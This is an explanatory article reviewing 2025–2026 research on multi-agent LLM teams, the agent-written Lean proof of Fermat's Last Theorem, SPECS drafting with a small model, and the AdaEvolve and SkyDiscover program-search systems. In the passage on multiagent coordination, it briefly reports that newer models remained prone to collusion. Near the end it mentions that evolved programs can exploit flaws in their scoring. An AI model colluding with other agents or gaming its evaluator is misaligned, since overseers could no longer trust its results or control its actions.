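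Later work found larger benefits on harder problems. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), Park, Kontonis and colleagues gave agents no roles, only a shared directory for notes and results. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, a team solved as many tasks as four times as many agents working alone. Four communicating copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also compressed a program that recognises handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four separate attempts and 2,461 for the best human solution.

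Both setups used the same model, so communication must explain the difference. But these agents had none of the job titles and set phases that ChatDev and MetaGPT rely on, and separate attempts could do better when computation was limited or the agents had no clear measure of progress.

### The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for any $n$ above 2. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In several earlier attempts that failed, the agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively.

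They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory, developed with other researchers. Prove2Me maps every statement the proof needs and their dependencies, so an agent can find one that is ready to work on. It stores statements and proofs in separate files so that many agents can work at once. It also describes each statement in plain language so that agents can find and reuse earlier results.

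This supports Cemri and colleagues' view about as well as any real case could. The agents could do the mathematics but still failed until someone organised the work better. It was not a controlled experiment, though. The failed attempts supplied about 7% of the substantive lines in the final proof, and a researcher occasionally told the agents what to do next. The model was also far stronger than any in MAST-Data, and Prove2Me seems very unlikely to have got GPT-4o through the same proof.

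A second run makes the model look more important. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher steering them. They used a third as many output tokens as the first team, and their proof was a seventh as long. They ran on an early version of Fable 5.2, a newer model than the one behind the September proof. The researchers made one agent the lead and the rest helpers, told the lead to divide up the work, gave all the agents a shared database and code repository, and left them to work out the rest.

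A stronger model thus seems to need less of its organisation designed in advance. How much less is unclear, because the second team had many more agents and started with more help. It received a list of 60 statements to prove, 59 of them milestones on the way to the theorem, along with 47 smaller results that the first team had already proved.

Some of the obstacles came from system design rather than the agents' intelligence. When the researchers ran 100 agents on one shared machine, they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. They solved this by giving each agent its own virtual machine. A team of 1,000 agents also wouldn't suit most jobs. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of app development, each agent used the fewest tokens when the team had about eight agents, and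 total use kept rising as the team grew.

Fermat's Last Theorem also suits teams unusually well because it breaks into thousands of smaller statements and Lean rejects any proof with a faulty step. Lean thus gave the agents the reliable external checking that ChatDev's reviewer failed to provide. Most work that companies want to give agents has no such checker, so the proof is weak evidence of how often a team would catch its own mistakes in a task such as writing a market report.

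The claim about theory of mind has held up surprisingly well through more than a year of progress in models. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, sending a clear request and getting a result back, but still stumble when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. ZenML's summary of that research, *Multiagent AI Systems in Production*, adds that newer models coordinated better but remained prone to collusion and to all making the same decision. The Fermat rerun largely avoided the harder situation, since all 1,000 agents had the same goal and 999 of them expected a single lead to assign their work.

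## Faster and adaptive search with language models

Part of the advantage of a team of agents over a single agent comes from doing more computation at test time. Two of Cemri's main papers, on SPECS and AdaEvolve, are about using test-time compute better.

### SPECS: drafting with a small model

Beam search improves an LLM's answer by having the LLM write a few candidates for each step and continuing from the most promising one. A process reward model, which is trained to judge unfinished solutions, scores the candidates. The user has to wait while a large model writes every candidate.

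*SPECS* (Cemri, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) has a small model write some of the candidates and uses the large model to judge them. This can save time because an LLM must load its weights from memory for each token it writes, but can score a finished passage in one pass. The idea comes from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and the large model accepts only as much of it as keeps the output statistically the same as its own. SPECS is more lenient and may keep an unlikely draft if its reward is high.

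The method works as follows:

1. The large model writes $n$ candidate steps.
2. SPECS scores the candidates, picks one at random with a strong preference for high scores, and adds it to the solution.
3. If the best reward among the candidates exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the small model writes the next candidates.
4. The process repeats until the solution is complete.

The large model goes first because of an experiment in which it wrote the first eight steps of each solution. The small model could finish the solution almost as well as the large one when the reward model rated those steps highly, but it almost never succeeded when the rating was low. A higher $\tau$ therefore delays the switch to the small model, although one passage in the paper describes the reverse. The published pseudocode has no way to return the work to the large model if a later step is hard.

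The score for candidate $Y_i$, given the solution so far ($\text{tr}$), is

$$S_i = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(Y_i\mid \text{tr})}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(Y_i\mid \text{tr})} + \beta\, r(Y_i\mid \text{tr})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{target}}$ is the probability the large model assigns to the candidate, $\pi_{\text{gen}}$ is the probability assigned by whichever model wrote it, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets how much the reward counts. SPECS picks candidate $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{S_i}$. If the large model wrote the candidates, the first term is zero and only the reward matters.

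Suppose the small model writes two drafts and $\beta$ is 5. Draft A has a reward of 0.9, but the large model assigns it a tenth of the probability that the small model does. Draft B has a reward of 0.7, and both models assign it the same probability. A scores $-2.3 + 4.5 = 2.2$ and B scores 3.5, so SPECS picks B about 79% of the time. With $\beta$ at 20, it would pick A about 85% of the time.

This rule has a theoretical basis. The ideal is a model that earns high rewards without straying too far from the large model, and its distribution is proportional to $\pi_{\text{target}}\,e^{\beta r}$. That is the same as $\pi_{\text{draft}}\,e^{S}$, so drafts from the small model, weighted by $e^{S}$, can stand in for samples from the ideal. The authors prove that the gap between SPECS and the ideal, measured by KL divergence, shrinks as the number of candidates grows:

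$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{SPECS}}, \pi^\star_\beta) \le \tilde{O}\!\left(H\, C^2\, \frac{e^{2\beta R}}{n^{3/2}}\right)$$

$H$ is the maximum number of steps, $R$ is the highest possible reward, and $C$ measures how far the two models' probabilities can differ. The proof assumes a perfect reward model and a slightly modified algorithm. An appendix extends it to noisy rewards.

The theorem explains the form of the rule but guarantees nothing at practical settings. Cemri and colleagues recommend setting $\beta$ to twice the token budget. Even with a budget of 10 tokens and a maximum reward of 1, $e^{2\beta R}$ is about $2 \times 10^{17}$, while $n^{3/2}$ is only 64 for 16 candidates.

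### How much time SPECS saves

The researchers tested a pair of Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and a pair of Llama 3 models, with 1 and 8 billion. They used all 40 problems from AMC23, a school mathematics contest, and samples of 100 problems each from MATH500 and the harder OlympiadBench. The table compares SPECS with beam search by the large model, with four candidates per step.

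| Models and test | Beam search accuracy | SPECS accuracy | Beam search time | SPECS time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, AMC23 | 59.2% | 59.2% | 18.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Qwen, MATH500 | 69.3% | 77.0% | 11.2 s | 9.8 s |
| Qwen, OlympiadBench | 39.3% | 41.3% | 13.1 s | 13.1 s |
| Llama, AMC23 | 26.3% | 26.3% | 12.7 s | 15.4 s |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.0% | 35.3% | 8.4 s | 10.8 s |
| Llama, OlympiadBench | 17.0% | 18.0% | 13.0 s | 14.9 s |

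In the first row, SPECS took 19.1% less time, close to the maximum saving of about 18% given in the paper's abstract. With 16 candidates on MATH500, the saving was 26%, but the paper gives two different times for SPECS in that setting, 15.8 and 11.7 seconds. On OlympiadBench, SPECS never saved more than 6%.

The first row is also weaker evidence for drafting than it looks, because most of the time saved seems to come from shorter solutions, which is not the mechanism the paper describes. The time per step fell only from 1.46 to 1.42 seconds. Dividing the total times by these figures gives about 12.5 steps per problem for beam search and 10.4 for SPECS.

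With the Llama models, SPECS was 4% to 47% slower than beam search in all nine comparisons. The large model generated 78–98% of the steps, so using the small one could save little time. SPECS was at least as accurate as beam search in eight of the nine comparisons, which makes it a reasonable way to improve answers with this pair of models.

The selection rule improved accuracy on AMC23 with the Qwen pair. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 43.2% when the researchers removed the probability ratio from the score, and to 42.2% when they switched between models at random. Starting with the small model instead of the large one gave nearly the same accuracy but took 18.5 seconds.

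### Evolutionary program search and "Barbarians at the Gate"

In evolutionary program search, an LLM rewrites a program, an evaluator runs and scores the new version, and the better programs become starting points for further rewriting. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used this method to find new algorithms for matrix multiplication. OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA are similar open-source systems.

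The method suits research on computer systems because a researcher can run a proposed scheduling rule on a simulated workload and measure the result. *Barbarians at the Gate*, on which Cemri is the eighth author, is about this field. ADRS, the project behind the paper, has applied the method to ten systems problems. Its benchmarks include moving data cheaply between clouds and scheduling database transactions.

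### How AdaEvolve directs a search

Most of these systems fix their search settings before a run begins. Cemri and colleagues cite a circle-packing problem on which OpenEvolve converged only if someone stopped it after 100 iterations, changed its configuration and restarted it. AdaEvolve, released in February 2026, adjusts its settings during the run. It divides its programs into islands, separate populations that can develop different approaches, and tracks how quickly each island is improving.

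If a new program on island $k$ scores $f'$ and the island's previous best was $f_k^*$, the relative improvement is

$$\delta_t^{(k)} = \max\!\left(\frac{f' - f_k^*}{f_k^*},\,0\right)$$

AdaEvolve keeps a running average of the squared improvements:

$$G_t^{(k)} = \rho\, G_{t-1}^{(k)} + (1-\rho)\left(\delta_t^{(k)}\right)^2$$

The decay rate $\rho$ controls how slowly it forgets old progress. This improvement signal $G$ sets the island's probability of exploration, $I$, between a lower and an upper limit:

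$$I = I_{\min} + (I_{\max} - I_{\min})\,\frac{1}{1 + \sqrt{G + \epsilon}}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is tiny. With probability $I$, AdaEvolve picks from all the programs on the island for the LLM to rewrite. Otherwise it picks from the top quarter. AdaEvolve should therefore refine the best programs on an island that is improving and try others on one that is stuck.

A second control decides which island gets the next model call. Suppose one island improves its best score from 100 to 110 and another goes from 1 to 1.5. Measured against their own previous scores, they earn 0.10 and 0.50, so the search would favour the second island even though its programs are far worse. AdaEvolve instead divides both gains by the best score on any island, here 100, which gives 0.10 and 0.005. It then applies an upper confidence bound rule, which in its usual form picks the island with the largest value of

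$$\frac{R_k}{V_k} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_k}}$$

$R_k$ is the island's total reward and $V_k$ is its number of turns, both discounted so that recent turns count more. The second term favours islands that have had few turns. In this term, $n_k$ is the island's undiscounted number of turns, $N$ is the total for all islands, and $c$ sets the strength of the preference. AdaEvolve also copies strong programs between islands at intervals and adds a new island when $G$ is low on all of them.

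AdaEvolve uses its third control, Meta-Guidance, when every island has stalled. It prompts an LLM separately with the problem, the evaluator's code, the best program and the tactics that have already failed, and asks for new tactics. It then adds these to the prompts for the next rewrites.

In one run, the task was to pack 26 circles into a square to maximise the sum of their radii. The score reached 2.541 after seven iterations and then stopped improving. At iteration 15, Meta-Guidance suggested using SLSQP, a standard numerical optimisation routine, to adjust the circles' positions. The next program scored 2.610, and the run eventually reached 2.636.

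### Results against other systems

Cemri and colleagues ran each system three times on six mathematical problems and seven from ADRS, with 100 iterations per run and either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. AdaEvolve's best circle packing scored 2.636, narrowly beating AlphaEvolve's 2.635 and the best human result of 2.634. ShinkaEvolve also reached 2.636 with Gemini, as did GEPA with GPT-5 when it had 150 calls. AdaEvolve's advantage on this problem is its reliability. With GPT-5 it averaged 2.629, compared with 2.613 for GEPA and 2.531 for OpenEvolve.

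This table gives average scores on the systems tasks with GPT-5. Higher is better except for Cloudcast, where the figure is a cost.

| Task | Best human design | Best other system | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry (repairing network data) | 0.822 | 0.930 (OpenEvolve) | 0.952 |
| Cloudcast (moving data between clouds) | 626.2 | 689.9 (GEPA) | 662.3 |
| EPLB (balancing work across GPUs) | 0.1265 | 0.134 (GEPA) | 0.134 |
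| Prism (placing models on GPUs) | 21.89 | 26.26 (ShinkaEvolve) | 26.30 |
| LLM-SQL (reordering tables for reuse) | 0.692 | 0.713 (GEPA) | 0.746 |
| TXN (scheduling transactions) | 2,725 | 4,239 (OpenEvolve) | 4,317 |
| NS3 (controlling network congestion) | 69.0 | 92.2 (OpenEvolve) | 125.2 |

The gain on NS3 is large and well outside the variation between runs, but several others are tiny. With Gemini, OpenEvolve scores slightly higher than AdaEvolve on Telemetry (0.954 to 0.953), although the authors say that AdaEvolve wins all seven tasks with both models. GEPA also has a higher average than AdaEvolve with Gemini on signal processing, one of the mathematical problems (0.617 to 0.593). The 41% lower cost for moving data between clouds advertised in the announcement can't be relative to the best human design, which costs less than AdaEvolve's best result with either model.

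The broadest test of AdaEvolve is Frontier-CS, a set of 172 open-ended programming problems. With GPT-5 and 50 calls per problem, AdaEvolve averaged 61.33, compared with 50.75 for OpenEvolve, 47.79 for ShinkaEvolve and 43.04 for GEPA. This comparison is the best evidence that AdaEvolve improves on earlier systems, because it covers many problems and gives every system the same number of calls.

A single GPT-5 call averaged 20.64, so Cemri and colleagues say that AdaEvolve triples the model's performance. But AdaEvolve used 50 calls, so a fairer comparison would take the best of 50 independent GPT-5 attempts, an option their software includes.

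### Which controls matter

The authors also removed parts of AdaEvolve one at a time on two problems, with three GPT-5 runs for each version.

| Version | Circle packing | Signal processing |
|---|---|---|
| Full AdaEvolve | 2.629 ± 0.003 | 0.718 ± 0.019 |
| Fixed 30% exploration | 2.591 ± 0.048 | 0.681 ± 0.021 |
| Islands take turns | 2.618 ± 0.005 | 0.619 ± 0.054 |
| No Meta-Guidance | 2.521 ± 0.028 | 0.548 ± 0.011 |
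| Always two islands | 2.619 ± 0.007 | 0.551 ± 0.024 |
| Always five islands | 2.589 ± 0.018 | 0.609 ± 0.081 |

Removing Meta-Guidance lowers the score most on both problems, by far more than the variation between runs. It is less clear why Meta-Guidance helps. In the published pseudocode, the prompt for an ordinary rewrite contains only programs and any current tactic, while the prompt for proposing tactics also includes the evaluator's code. Removing Meta-Guidance therefore removes both the new tactics and information about how programs are scored. Putting the evaluator's code into every prompt would show which of the two matters more.

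The evidence for adaptive exploration is much weaker. On circle packing, fixing exploration at 30% lowers the score by less than the fixed version's standard deviation. On signal processing, the full system's average of 0.718 is suspicious, because in the main results 0.718 is its best run and its average is 0.698. If the average is 0.698, the loss from fixing exploration falls from 0.037 to 0.017, which is within the variation between runs.

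The formula itself barely changes the exploration rate in response to ordinary progress. Suppose, for illustration, that $\rho$ is 0.9 and exploration ranges from 0.10 to 0.70. An island that has stalled completely explores 70% of the time. If it then improves by 5%, $G$ becomes $0.1 \times 0.05^2 = 0.00025$, and exploration falls only to 69%. Changing $\rho$ would not help much, because a 5% gain can never move exploration by more than 5% of its range.

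This conflicts with the paper's account of the circle-packing run, in which the new tactic's 2.7% gain raised the signal and shifted the search decisively towards refining its best programs. Under the paper's formula, that gain would have moved exploration by less than 3% of its range. The first improvement, of 154%, would have had a real effect, but that effect would have faded as the run went on. Either the software doesn't follow the formula or the later shift had another cause.

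The comparison with fixed exploration may not test adaptation, because if the upper limit is well above 30%, the full system explores more than the fixed version for most of the run. A version fixed at the full system's average exploration rate would be a better control.

The same arithmetic makes it hard to distinguish productive islands from stalled ones using $G$. With $\rho$ at 0.9, a stalled island would need a single gain of about 45% to lift $G$ above 0.02, and about 110% to lift it above 0.12. If AdaEvolve used thresholds of that size for adding islands and requesting new tactics, it would treat most productive islands as stalled.

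The results on the number of islands are also puzzling. Keeping two islands throughout lowered the signal-processing score almost as much as removing Meta-Guidance did. Yet AdaEvolve never added an island in the signal-processing run that the authors describe in detail, which reached 0.718. If that run began with two islands, as the circle-packing run did, the ability to add more did not contribute to its score. Three runs per version are too few to determine how much that ability matters.

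### SkyDiscover and work since March 2026

AdaEvolve is one of the search methods in SkyDiscover. Liu and colleagues divide a search in SkyDiscover into four parts, which build the prompt, generate a program, score it and choose what to work on next. Researchers can replace one part without rewriting the others. AdaEvolve took about 2,500 lines of code, and its authors estimate that a standalone version would have needed more than 10,000.

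The framework also includes EvoX, which has an LLM rewrite the search strategy during a run. Cemri is fourth of its 17 authors. Liu and colleagues report that AdaEvolve improves faster in roughly the first 50 iterations, while EvoX does better in longer runs. EvoX gave the best result on three of four problems when they used AdaEvolve as its starting strategy. This combination lowered the cost on Cloudcast to 623.4, slightly below the best human design, but scored 26.27 on Prism, where EvoX from a random start reached 30.52.

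Other researchers have begun to build on these tools. *AgentDiscover* (2026) and *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026), both from October, cite SkyDiscover, which by then had appeared as a five-page paper at the ACM Conference on AI and Agentic Systems. In November, *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) used AdaEvolve as a baseline for a new search system, in SkyDiscover's default configuration except that it started with four islands. The researchers hid the evaluator's code from every method in all but one setting. This seems a sensible precaution against programs that exploit flaws in the scoring, but it also removes one of the main inputs to Meta-Guidance.

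*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* applies evolutionary search to the design of agent teams. The search receives the five to seven most frequent failure codes as feedback, and the researchers compare this with feedback that an LLM writes freely. Both versions start with the same team of an analyser, a solver and a verifier.

Cemri's latest confirmed research is on SkyDiscover and its search methods, and Cemri is one of the project's three listed contacts. Whether Cemri has since begun a new line of research is unconfirmed.
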